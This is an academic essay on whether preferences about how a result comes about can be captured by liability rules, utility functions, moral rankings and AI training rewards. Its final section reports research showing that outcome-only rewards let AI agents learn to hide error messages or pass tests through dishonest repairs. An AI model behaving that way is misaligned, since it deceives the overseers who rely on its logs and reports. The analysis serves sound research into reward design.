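In *Proximate Cause Explained*, Knobe and Shapiro (2021) describe some American cases that differ in little except a third party's state of mind. A city leaves a dangerous hole beside a street. If somebody carelessly knocks a passer-by into the hole, the city is liable, but if somebody deliberately pushes the passer-by in, the city is not. The city's carelessness and the fall may be the same in both cases.

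Again there are exceptions. A hotel that left its safe unlocked had to pay for jewellery that a burglar stole from it, although burglary is a deliberate crime. Leaving the safe unlocked was careless because it risked theft, so a theft can hardly excuse the hotel. That risk explains this result better than any general principle about deliberate acts.

Under an old legal maxim, no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. But courts also refuse to hold people liable for harm that comes about by a freakish route, including one that is freakish by the standard of the defendant's own plan. These rules conflict in the case of the gunman whose missed shot startled the wild pigs. He is liable under the maxim because he intended his victim's death, but not under the second rule, because the death came about by a freakish route.

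One way to reduce the conflict is to distinguish long routes from strange ones. In a well-known American case, a woman in California posted poisoned sweets to a victim thousands of miles away. The distance was no defense, because the poison did what she had planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a coincidence does not excuse a defendant who makes use of it. If the gunman had known about the pigs and fired to start a stampede, he would be liable. On this reading, an intention extends liability to the route the defendant had in mind, but not to every route to the same result. However, lawyers state the maxim without this limit.

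### Whether proximate cause is a fact or a verdict

With so many exceptions, one may doubt that judges are discovering a fact about causes. In December 1924, William Markowitz, a New York shopkeeper, illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy. The boy's mother tried to return it, but Markowitz refused, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it. He and a friend were shooting at a target on a cellar door when a shot went through and blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. Markowitz had to pay $23,000. The court explained that his "active force" had not yet "come to rest in a position of apparent safety". It took this test from the Harvard professor Joseph Beale, but Beale thought the force came to rest once a dangerous object reached an adult, as the rifle had.

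*Formalists* such as Beale held that proximate cause is an objective relation between events, which a judge identifies first and then uses to decide who is responsible. Their opponents, the *legal realists*, thought that judges decide who is responsible first. On this view, the court decided that Markowitz ought to pay and then called his act the proximate cause. A leading American textbook, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, suggests that "responsible cause" would be a better term.

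Courts have sometimes openly decided cases on policy grounds. In the nineteenth century, New York courts made a railway whose sparks started a fire pay only for the first building that burned, because paying for a whole town might have ruined the railway. But Knobe and Shapiro argue that the realists go too far. Many American states have barred people from suing close relatives for negligence. A drunk driver who runs over his wife may therefore owe her nothing, but no judge would deny that he caused her injuries. Formalists have trouble with cases like the hole beside the street, where the outcome depends on how wrongly the second person behaved.

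Knobe and Shapiro propose that people judge liability in three steps. They first judge whether an act was *abnormal*, meaning that it broke a norm. This affects how far they see the act as a cause, which in turn affects whom they hold liable. The moral judgements at the beginning and end are different, so the reasoning isn't circular. An act can be abnormal because it is wrong or because it is rare. In experiments, people asked for a "normal" amount of television to watch in a day give a figure between what they think is average and what they think is ideal.

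Their best-known evidence comes from a story about a receptionist who keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though both often do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take one, and later there are none left when the receptionist needs to write down an important message. The problem would not have arisen if either had not taken a pen, but people say that the professor caused it and the assistant did not.

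A model by Thomas Icard and colleagues makes this exact. Someone judging whether an act was a cause sometimes imagines that it did not happen, and checks whether it was necessary for the result. At other times they imagine that it did happen, and check whether it was sufficient. The more normal the act, the more often they imagine it happening. Let *c* be how often they do so, and *a* how often they imagine the other person's act happening. If the result needs both acts, each is fully necessary, and the act under judgement is sufficient only when the other one also happens. Its strength as a cause is therefore

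(1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × *a*.

Suppose people imagine a permitted act happening 80% of the time and a forbidden one 20% of the time. If the professor and the assistant were both allowed to take pens, each would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. If only the assistant is allowed to, the professor's score rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the assistant's falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The assistant now counts as less of a cause because the professor broke a rule.

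Two other experiments make it less likely that people's judgments about the pens simply reflect a wish to blame the professor. In the first, Sue buys a left-hand bookend and her husband Bill gets the matching right-hand one from a friend, so they end up with a pair. People see Sue as less of a cause of the couple having the pair if Bill stole his bookend than if he bought it, although having a pair of bookends is not something to blame anyone for.

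In the second experiment, Billy and Suzy both walk into a room with a motion detector that either of them alone would have set off. Neither act is necessary and each is sufficient, so the formula reduces to *c*, and a forbidden act should count as *less* of a cause. People did rate Billy as less of a cause when his boss had told him to stay away, whereas a wish to blame him should have raised his rating.

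Knobe and Shapiro apply the model to the law by proposing that a later event breaks the causal chain only if it is more abnormal than the defendant's act. They test this against the cases in *Prosser and Keeton*, which they chose because its authors take the realist side, and many of the cases fit. A careless driver who injures someone is liable for the further harm if a doctor then treats the injury carelessly, but not if a nurse attacks the patient out of spite. The case of the hole beside the street also fits, as does Markowitz's case, since the mother who hid the rifle badly was no more at fault than the man who sold it.

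Knobe and Shapiro have to amend their theory for other cases that don't fit it. For the unlocked safe, they suggest that people do take wrongdoing into account when the defendant's duty was to guard against it, but they had no experiment to support this. Their model also wrongly predicts that a speeding driver should be liable for hitting a child who suddenly runs into the road. They justify this exception on policy grounds, arguing that otherwise anyone who did something wrong would have to insure everyone they met.

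The model also has no scale for comparing rarity with wrongdoing. Someone who leaves oil residue in a tank is liable if lightning makes it explode. Knobe and Shapiro explain the liability by saying that lightning involves no moral wrong, but lightning is also extremely rare, and their theory treats rare events as abnormal too. The model's prediction for the exploding lamp in *Hughes* is equally unclear. Their evidence is more convincing on why deliberate wrongdoing breaks the causal chain than on how courts treat freak accidents.

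Even if judges reason about causation like everyone else, they may be wrong to. In *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, Levin Güver and Markus Kneer found that people rated an agent as more of a cause of a harm when the agent had broken a norm, even if the norm was silly or had nothing to do with the harm. This makes it harder for Knobe and Shapiro to defend the law's interest in normality. They suggest that normality tracks the possibilities a reasonable person would consider before acting, which is a good reason to treat carelessness as more normal than murder. But breaking a pointless rule doesn't affect how predictable an accident is, so Güver and Kneer think the effect may well be a bias that courts should not copy.

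Felipe Jiménez objects to relying on lay concepts. He argues that people trained in law help to determine what legal concepts mean, so a survey of ordinary speakers can't settle what proximate cause is. A related doubt appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is that whether someone really caused a harm should not depend on what most people think causation is. Knobe and Shapiro can answer that they mainly tested their theory against decided cases, and that it fits many of these better than foreseeability does. This supports their account of how judges reason, but it doesn't show that judges ought to reason that way.

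All these rules determine who must pay for a harm, and they don't rank ways of achieving a goal. The judges in *Doughty* did not think it better to be burned by an eruption than by a splash. Negligence law also doesn't penalise a bad route that hurts nobody. If no child had come down the street that evening, the workmen would have been just as careless but would have owed nothing. A donor may object to a fund-raiser's lie even if they lost nothing by it, but a judge in a negligence case would then have no harm to trace to anyone.

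## Whether a preference over routes fits in a utility function

Economists and decision theorists usually describe what a person wants with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The outcomes are typically end states, such as how much money each person has. When outcomes are described this way, someone who cares about routes can look inconsistent, and theorists disagree about how far a fuller description of the outcomes solves the problem.

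### The chair and the mango

Sen imagines a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host insisted they sit there, but will not walk over and take it. Whether the host insisted or the guest took the chair, the same people would end up in the same chairs, so the two cases differ only in who made the choice.

Sen gives four possible explanations. The guest may want a reputation for being considerate, which could bring benefits later, or may dislike the looks people give someone who rushes for the best chair. The guest may also think it wrong to grab the chair, or may simply follow a rule of good manners without thinking about morality. Only the last two explanations involve a preference for the route itself, because a guest with either of those motives would still hold back with no one watching and nothing to gain. An economist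 who sees the guest walk past the chair can't tell which explanation is right.

Sen's other example concerns someone who prefers mangoes to apples but never takes the last mango from a basket.

| Fruit in the basket | What the person takes |
|---|---|
| Two mangoes and two apples | A mango |
| One mango and two apples | An apple |

These choices break a standard rule of consistency. Someone who picks an option from a menu should pick it again from a smaller menu that still contains it. Here the person picks a mango from the full basket but switches to an apple when one of the two mangoes is removed. No utility function over fruit can produce both choices, because the first requires a mango to have higher utility than an apple, and the second requires the reverse.

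The conflict disappears if "a mango" and "the last mango" count as different outcomes. If taking a mango and leaving another has a utility of 3, taking an apple has 2, and taking the last mango has 1, the person takes a mango from the full basket, because 3 is more than 2, and an apple from the smaller one, because 2 is more than 1.

Taking the last mango leaves none for anyone else, so the two baskets also differ in their end states. The person may refuse the last mango only because they want others to have one. But Sen adds that the same person would be very pleased if somebody pressed the last mango on them. The basket would be just as empty, so a person who refuses to take the last mango but gladly receives it must care about who chooses. The utility function then needs one more entry, perhaps a 3 for receiving the last mango from someone else.

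To accommodate such preferences, Sen concludes, economists must give up some of the regularities they usually expect in people's choices.

### Putting the route into the outcome

The same method works for any route. The theorist gives a number U(r, x) to each pair of a route *r* and a culmination outcome *x*, rather than to each outcome alone. If a person can rank all the pairs, and the ranking never runs in a circle, the theorist can number them in order from worst to best. An infinite list needs a further technical condition. A reward defined on an agent's whole trajectory, and not only on its last state, works the same way.

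Having to rank every pair is a real restriction. Sen points out that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. He uses the old story of a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. The donkey could sensibly eat either one, since neither is worse than the other. But giving both haystacks the same number would misdescribe the donkey, because it would imply that a little extra hay on the left would settle the choice, when an undecided donkey might stay undecided. Someone who can't say whether a dishonest success is better or worse than an honest failure is in the same position.

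It would be convenient if people's feelings about routes and about results simply added up:

U(r, x) = v(r) + u(x).

Suppose a hospital trustee minds a fund-raiser's lie exactly as much as losing 300 dollars. The trustee is then indifferent between 500 dollars raised honestly and 800 raised by lying, and between 1,000 raised honestly and 1,300 raised by lying. Preferences are *separable* when, as here, the value of the route can be added to the value of the result. With ten routes and ten results, a separable function needs twenty numbers, while a function that gives each pair of route and result its own number needs a hundred.

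In *Valuing Processes* (2007), Martin Sandbu examines when preferences over processes stay consistent and when they are separable from preferences over end states. One necessary condition for separability is that changing the route never reverses the order of two results. The spectators who divided money between pairs of workers show how this condition can fail. A meritocrat prefers 3 dollars each to 6 and nothing if a lottery decided who got the money, but prefers 6 and nothing if one worker earned it. If total utility were the utility of the result, u, plus the utility of the route, v, then v(r) would cancel out of each comparison because both options share the same route. The choice after the lottery would then require u(3, 3) to be greater than u(6, 0), and the choice after the work would require u(6, 0) to be greater than u(3, 3).

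The meritocrat is still consistent. A utility function can give 2 to the equal split after a lottery and to the unequal split after unequal work, and 1 to the other combinations. But nobody could build this function by first scoring the divisions on their own and then subtracting a penalty for bad routes, because which division is good depends on the route.

### The charge of emptiness

If a theorist may always describe outcomes in finer detail, no set of choices need ever count as irrational. John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes his example of Maurice, who would choose staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home.

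Maurice's preferences run in a circle, so no numbers fit them. But Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have climbed a mountain would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If these are two different outcomes, his ranking from best to worst is:

1. staying at home when the alternative was Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
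4. staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering.

This ranking agrees with all three of Maurice's choices and is not circular. Deciding which differences make two courses of events different outcomes is called the *individuation of outcomes*. Maurice keeps his preferences consistent by individuating outcomes more finely.

The problem with redescribing outcomes is that it can make any set of choices consistent. Suppose someone picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* for no reason. If we label each option with the alternative offered alongside it, the three choices involve six different outcomes. No outcome appears in more than one choice, so the choices cannot conflict, and the rule against circular preferences would rule out nothing.

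Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Most people would agree that fraud makes such a difference, so a theorist may distinguish 500 dollars raised honestly from 500 raised by lying. A mango picked on a Tuesday is the same outcome as a mango picked on a Wednesday, unless something else about the day matters. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home only if looking like a coward is a reason to prefer one of them. In another version, Broome lets a theorist draw any distinction but requires a rational person to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in ways that don't matter.

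Both versions require someone to judge which preferences are reasonable, and many decision theorists want to avoid that. They follow David Hume, who wrote that reason does not forbid preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". On their view, a preference can be irrational only if it conflicts with the person's other preferences or rests on a false belief. Broome argues that they can't keep this position, because they must either accept that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves or admit that consistency rules out nothing in practice.

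James Dreier proposed a solution that relies only on Maurice's own attitudes. Maurice is asked to imagine staying at home as it would be if the alternative were Rome, and to say whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, he cares about what he turned down, and his preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed and didn't care, his preferences are not rational.

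Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing, and loves Rome even more, but being in Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. In her case Rome divides into two outcomes, rather than home. She would always rather go to the mountains than stay at home, so she fails Dreier's test, although her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Dreier could reply by testing every possible comparison of this kind. Mamou thinks this would be implausibly demanding, because people would have to consider choices they could never face before anyone accepted their ordinary ones.

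Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that a description already includes everything relevant to the person choosing, so it can't settle whether the description is right. That would require a further theory of how people represent their choices. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* reviews the main attempted solutions and finds that each leaves the requirements of rationality either too permissive or unjustified. The paper suggests abandoning the finer descriptions and accepting that these requirements don't hold in every situation. Maurice could then have circular preferences and still be rational, but no utility function would describe his preferences.

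The charge of emptiness is most damaging to someone who wants to use the theory to criticise people's choices, but someone who only wants to record what a person cares about can accept it. A greengrocer needs to know if a customer objects to mangoes picked on Tuesdays, whether or not the objection is reasonable. But a description that the greengrocer makes up after each sale to fit what the customer bought will not help with the next sale. To be useful, a description has to specify in advance which features matter. "Never takes the last one" does this, because it also predicts what the person will do with the last chair and the last slice of cake.

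### Why the mother tosses a coin

Lotteries are difficult for a different reason, because what people like about a fair draw seems to be a property of the draw, not of any of its results. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond compared two policies affecting two people, A and B. A coin toss determines what happens under each.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy α | A gets the benefit | A gets the benefit |
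| Policy β | A gets the benefit | B gets the benefit |

Suppose society is indifferent between A having the benefit and B having it, and gives each result a utility of 1. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For both policies it is

½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1,

so a society that follows expected utility must be indifferent between them. Diamond preferred β, because it gives B a fair chance and α gives B none.

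This preference breaks the *sure-thing principle*, under which people should ignore any state of the world in which two options have the same result. If the coin lands heads, A gets the benefit under both policies, so only tails should matter. On tails, the choice is between A and B, and society is indifferent between them, so it should be indifferent between the policies too. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that social choices should obey expected utility, as individual choices do. Diamond was willing to accept the sure-thing principle for individuals, who may reasonably care only about final states, but thought that society also has an interest in how it chooses.

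Mark Machina illustrated the same problem with a family example in 1989. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either.

If each child's having the treat has a utility of 10, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, exactly the same as handing it over. Changing the numbers does not help. If she slightly favours Abigail and gives Benjamin's having it only 9, the toss is worth 9.5 and giving the treat to Abigail is worth 10. Whatever the numbers, and however biased the coin, the expected utility of the toss is

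p × u(Abigail) + (1 − p) × u(Benjamin).

This is an average of the two utilities, so it can't be higher than the larger one. A mother who maximises expected utility over end states may therefore be willing to toss the coin, but she will never strictly prefer to.

The mother can strictly prefer a coin toss to choosing a child herself if the outcome includes how the child got the treat. Suppose it is worth 12 for either child to get the treat through a fair toss, and 10 for either child to get it because she chose that child. The toss is then worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12, and choosing a child is worth 10.

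The finer description also explains why the mother need not toss again after Abigail wins, a problem Machina raises. Benjamin argues that she should, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. If she cared about tosses in the way he suggests, she would have to agree, both now and after every later toss. Machina thinks a real mother would tell him that he had his chance. On the finer description, giving Abigail the treat once she has won fairly is worth 12, and another toss could not be worth more.

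Some philosophers keep the outcomes as they are and change the rule for evaluating lotteries. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) rejects the idea that someone who pursues their ends efficiently must obey expected utility theory. (The separability in its title concerns different states of the world, as in the sure-thing principle, not routes and results.) The usual argument is that people who violate the theory do badly by their own standards when they face a series of choices. The paper answers that a person may value an uncertain prospect in its own right, not just for the results it might bring. If the mother values the toss itself, any argument that she does badly by her own standards has to count what the toss was worth to her.

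This reply places the value where the mother would probably say it is. The finer description has to place it in Abigail's having the treat *when Benjamin might have won*, which makes the outcome depend partly on something that never happened.

### Outcomes that fit only one state of the world

The finer description also conflicts with the best-known foundation for expected utility, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage began with states of the world, such as heads and tails, and consequences, such as who gets the treat. As Mamou explains, an act assigns a consequence to each state. Savage required people to have preferences over every act that can be defined this way, including acts that no one could perform and acts with the same consequence in every state.

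That requirement is harmless when the consequences are plain end states, since Abigail could get the treat whichever way the coin lands. It causes trouble when a consequence includes how the result came about, as in "Abigail gets the treat because she won a fair toss". Savage's framework contains an act that produces this consequence on both heads and tails. But if Abigail gets the treat either way, she did not win a fair toss, so the mother has to rank something that contradicts itself. The last mango raises the same problem, because one of the acts in the framework assigns "taking the last mango" to a state in which the basket holds two mangoes.

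Savage needed these strange acts because he used them to measure beliefs and values. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, he would offer them a choice between a bet on rain and a bet on snow, both with the same prize. This works only if the prize can follow either event and is worth the same in both cases, which rules out a prize that makes sense only when it rains.

Broome calls this demand the *rectangular field assumption*. One response is that people can sometimes form a preference about an impossible option. Dreier, for example, asks Maurice to compare mountaineering with a version of staying at home that would never be available beside it. That seems harder for the mother, since it isn't clear what she should imagine. Another response is to use a different theory. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gives both probabilities and desirabilities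 to propositions, so the mother has to compare only things that she thinks could be true. Jeffrey's theory is less precise than Savage's, though, because her preferences no longer fix a single set of probabilities. So consistent preferences about fair lotteries may still be possible, but the difficulty with Savage's theory limits which theory can describe them.

### Turning a constraint into a goal

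Moral philosophers have a similar project. *Consequentialists* hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Their critics argue that some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcome. The doctrine of double effect, for example, implies this about some killings. To *consequentialise* a critic's theory is to find a ranking of outcomes on which the same acts are right under consequentialism as under that theory.

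The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates the method with promises. Many people think that Abe should not break his promise even if this would prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A theorist can start by defining the outcome of an act as everything that would be the case if Abe performed it, including the act itself. Broken promises can then count as bad in themselves. Suppose each one has a value of −1. If Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs and the total is −2. If he breaks it, the total is −1. This implies that Abe should break his promise, which is the verdict the theorist wanted to avoid.

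Giving broken promises a larger penalty doesn't help, because two of them are still worse than one. The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking. In Abe's ranking, his own broken promise might count for −5 and anyone else's for −1. Keeping his promise then scores −2 and breaking it scores −5, so he should keep it. A bystander has no such reason to care more about Abe's promise than about Bert's or Carl's, and may hope that Abe breaks his. Defenders such as Douglas Portmore say this solution isn't just a trick, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

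If breaking his own promise counts as −5, Abe should still break it to prevent six other people from breaking theirs. If the constraint is absolute, no finite number is large enough. Dreier suggests giving promise-breaking priority over everything else, so that other considerations matter only when acts are equal in this respect. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a version for lying, in which each person assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies. Infinite values cause a problem for expected utility. If every act carries some risk that Abe will break his promise, every act has an expected value of minus infinity, so he has no reason to choose a risk of one in a million over a risk of one in two.

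The rankings may also have to depend on time. Suppose Abe can avoid breaking two of his own promises next week only by breaking one today. If his ranking counts only his own broken promises, breaking today's ranks higher than keeping it. Some defenders of constraints think breaking it would be wrong too. To match their view, Abe's ranking has to give extra weight to the promise he would be breaking now.

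One reason to consequentialise a theory of constraints, as Seth Lazar does, is to apply decision theory to it when people don't know what their acts will lead to. But verdicts about cases with certain outcomes don't settle what to do when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that an act by Abe would definitely stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but has a probability *p* of making him break his own. Inaction scores −2. If Abe's own broken promise counts for −5, the act scores −5*p*, so he should do it if *p* is below 0.4. If it counts for −50, he should do it only if *p* is below 0.04. With either number, he shouldn't act in the original case, where he would certainly break his promise. Applying decision theory therefore requires deciding how bad that would be, as well as whether it is forbidden.

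Other philosophers object that the new theory gives the wrong explanation even when it gives the right verdict. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Christopher Howard, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard thinks killing the sixth would be wrong because of that person's value. A consequentialist who relies on a personal ranking seems to say it would be wrong because you should prefer not to kill anyone yourself. Portmore replies that one explanation can rest on the other. The victim's value may be why you should prefer not to kill, and that preference may in turn make the killing wrong.

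Dreier goes further and regards the two theories as different notations for one moral view, like Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. The dispute matters to someone who wants to know *why* Abe should keep his promise, but much less to someone who, like Lazar, only needs a function that gives the right verdicts.

### Verdicts that no ranking reproduces

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the method fails for some moral theories. Brown treats an outcome as an entire possible world, and defines consequentialism as the claim that right acts are those that maximise a single ranking of worlds. A theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions. The same worlds must be right whoever is choosing among them, every choice must include at least one right option, and if one world is right and another wrong in one set of options, the wrong one must never be right in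 any set that includes both.

The promise constraint violates the condition about who is choosing. Suppose that in one world only Abe keeps his promise, and in another only Bert and Carl keep theirs. Abe should choose the first world if the choice is his, and Bert should choose the second if it is his, so no single ranking of the two worlds can match both choices.

The obvious reply is to rank pairs of a world and a person, as we in effect do when we give Abe his own ranking. Abe and Bert could then both be maximising respect for their own promises, just as both runners in a race have the goal of winning, although a different finish would achieve it for each. Brown answers that too many of these rankings fit the theory equally well, and none of them is "the good" that everyone ought to maximise. Nobody ever has to choose between a world as it is for Abe and a world as it is for Bert, so a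 theorist can reverse the order of two such pairs without changing what anyone should do. Having so many rankings is a problem for someone who believes that morality has one goal, but not much of a problem for someone who wants to describe Abe alone, because Abe needs only his own part of the ranking.

Moral dilemmas are harder to accommodate. If Abe has carelessly promised to be in two towns at noon, and breaking a promise is always wrong, then he acts wrongly whatever he does. But when a ranking of finitely many options has no circles, at least one option has nothing ranked above it, and a consequentialist has to call that option right. Martin Peterson suggests allowing the ranking to be circular, so that every option has something better than it. No utility function can represent a circular ranking, because an option's number would have to be greater than itself. Dreier instead rejects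 such dilemmas, arguing that a theory on which no option is right is implausible.

An incomplete ranking doesn't produce a dilemma either. If neither of Abe's broken promises is worse than the other, he is in the position of Sen's donkey and may choose either. Brown defends this treatment with the example of a promise to show a visitor one of Britain's most impressive sights. If no sight is more impressive than Salisbury Cathedral, the visitor can't complain about being taken there, even if we can't say how it compares with Stonehenge.

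The condition about menus rules out theories that only require doing nearly as well as possible. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. When the options produce 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the threshold falls to 80, and 80 becomes right although the option worth 100 is still there. As with the mango, the verdict on one option changes because a different option was removed from the menu.

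A moral theorist could try to escape the charge of inconsistency as the mango-eater did, by making the menu part of the outcome. Brown objects, as with Abe and Bert, that too many rankings would then fit. But Brown's conditions about choosers and menus also depend on an assumption much like Savage's, that any person could face a choice among any set of worlds, including worlds in which that person never existed. Brown acknowledges that this is unrealistic. If a world includes the fact that Abe is choosing, Bert can never face the same choice, so no verdict about Bert can conflict with a verdict about Abe. If it also includes the menu, no world appears on two menus, and only the problem of dilemmas remains.

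That escape brings back Broome's objection, because a ranking in which no outcome appears twice can reproduce almost any list of verdicts, including arbitrary ones. The ranking for Abe's promises is better because it depends mainly on whether Abe himself is breaking a promise. Anyone who knows this can work out what he should do in cases that nobody has listed.

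## What a reward for the result can and cannot express

Anyone who knows which promises Abe has broken can apply a ranking written for him, but a training reward has to come from a scorer, and the scorer's record may leave out the fact people care about.

### Two routes, one record

Write f(τ) for the record that a trajectory τ leaves with the scorer. A reward that depends only on the record has the form R(τ) = g(f(τ)), where g gives a number to each possible record. If two trajectories τ and τ′ leave the same record, so that f(τ) = f(τ′), then

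R(τ) = g(f(τ)) = g(f(τ′)) = R(τ′).

This holds for every possible g. Even if people admire one route and are outraged by the other, the scorer sees the same record both times and has to give the same reward. A scorer who randomizes the reward still gives identical records the same reward on average.

An outcome reward is the extreme case, because f then keeps only the final result. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that rewarding software-repair agents for passing the tests puts every successful attempt in one class. Such a reward can't favour a short, tidy repair over a long, clumsy one, or an honest repair over a dishonest one that passes the same tests.

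*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a human scorer who compares two logs, forms a belief about what happened behind each, and tends to choose the one with the higher expected value. The scorer can guess at what a log leaves out, but those guesses depend only on the log. The scorer therefore can't distinguish two trajectories that leave the same log, and in this respect is no better placed than a program that sees only the log.

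In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics software and may add a command that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same with or without the command, so the choices of a person who sees only the log reveal only an average of the values they place on the two kinds of success. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback, from a person whose beliefs the learner knows exactly, can fit many valuations equally well. In this example, some of those valuations place an arbitrarily high value on succeeding with the errors hidden.

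The result is worse when the installation fails. An agent that hides the error leaves the same log as one that never tried to install anything. A person who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one showing an error. Training on this preference teaches the agent to hide its errors.

When two routes earn the same reward, the reward favours neither, so something else must determine which one the agent learns. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies a common training method that has an agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. In the paper's simplified model, when several routes are equally good at earning reward, the one that was most likely at the start gradually replaces the others. An agent that starts with mostly honest habits may therefore stay honest under an outcome reward, but only because it started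 with those habits.

### When a suitable reward exists

Conversely, a reward on records can reproduce people's whole ranking of trajectories if there are finitely many trajectories, people can rank them all without cycles, and they are indifferent between any two that leave the same record.

As with pairs of a route and a result, we can number the trajectories from worst to best, giving tied trajectories the same number. Trajectories with the same record are tied, so each record gets only one number.

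So when no reward suits a ranking of this kind, the problem is that the record leaves out something relevant, not that rewards are numbers. A reward could penalise the lorry that crossed the Jacques' field if the record included their refusal. The construction works for any ranking, however odd, which invites the objection that it is empty, but that objection matters little to a designer who has already chosen a ranking.

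These numbers put routes in the right order, but an agent rarely knows for certain which route a plan will produce. If a plan has a 90% chance of a good route and a 10% chance of a terrible one, whether to choose it depends on *how much* worse the terrible route is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when a reward can also capture preferences over such gambles. The reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. The paper shows that a suitable value u for whole histories exists exactly when a person's preferences over gambles are complete, contain no cycles and meet two further conditions, *independence* and *continuity*.

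The designer can then pay out that value step by step. If the agent has followed the history h and the next event is t, its reward for that step is

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel, and the rewards add up to the value of the complete history minus the value of the empty one, so the total can depend on any part of the route. But calculating each reward requires a record of everything that has happened so far.

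### Rewards without memory

Researchers usually avoid that burden by using a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the state in the Jacques case records only where the lorry is. Crossing the field should score more than going round after permission, and less after a refusal. But a Markov reward has only one number for crossing and one for going round, so it must rank them the same way in both cases.

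Bowling and colleagues identify the exact condition that such preferences break. A Markov reward exists only if putting an event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Let A be crossing and B be going round. The left side must be positive when t is permission and negative when t is a refusal. Neither factor can be negative, so the two requirements conflict.

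Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example in which the agent chooses between two actions at each of two points. The designer accepts any agent that uses each action once. If the total reward is the sum of one number for each choice, then

R(1, 2) + R(2, 1) = R(1, 1) + R(2, 2),

because both sides contain the same four numbers. The two acceptable patterns therefore can't both score more than the two unacceptable ones. A robot on a grid that may go in any direction, as long as it never changes direction, raises the same difficulty.

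Such cases are common. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, nearly every setting they tried produced some sets that no Markov reward could express. Failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies became less alike. A designer can check in advance with the paper's efficient algorithm, which produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The designer also has to know which environment the agent will work in, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward expresses it in both.

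Adding one entry to the state, to record whether the owner has agreed, solves the problem with the field. *Reward Machines* (2020) turns this into a general method, in which a small automaton changes its internal state as events occur and sets the reward accordingly. In one task, an agent has to reach an office without breaking any decorations. If it breaks one, the automaton ends the attempt with no reward, and otherwise the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving. The reward for the result therefore depends on how the agent got there. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues recommend such machines for preferences that extend over time.

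An automaton with finite memory can track the order of steps or whether the agent has ever broken a rule. It can't keep an unlimited count, so it couldn't check that an agent had returned exactly as many files as it borrowed if that number had no limit. Memory also makes learning harder, because the agent may need to learn a different response for each thing it might remember. Ten yes-or-no entries in memory multiply the number of states by 1,024. A reward that could depend on every detail of a history would make learning far harder still, since with ten possible events at each step there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps.

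This limit matters less for agents built on language models, because their state usually includes the conversation so far. If the owner refused permission in that conversation, the state includes the refusal, but it would not include a refusal made by telephone.

### Rules about a mixture of routes

An agent's expected reward is an average over its possible trajectories, so a lottery can't score higher than both of its results. Expected reward therefore can't capture Diamond's preference for a fair coin toss over either result unless the record includes the toss, so that the scorer can reward it.

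Some requirements concern how often an agent does each thing. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or go back. Suppose a moment at the base earns w₀ and a moment in the two regions earns w₁ and w₂. The required mixture earns an average of

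(w₀ + w₁ + w₂)/3.

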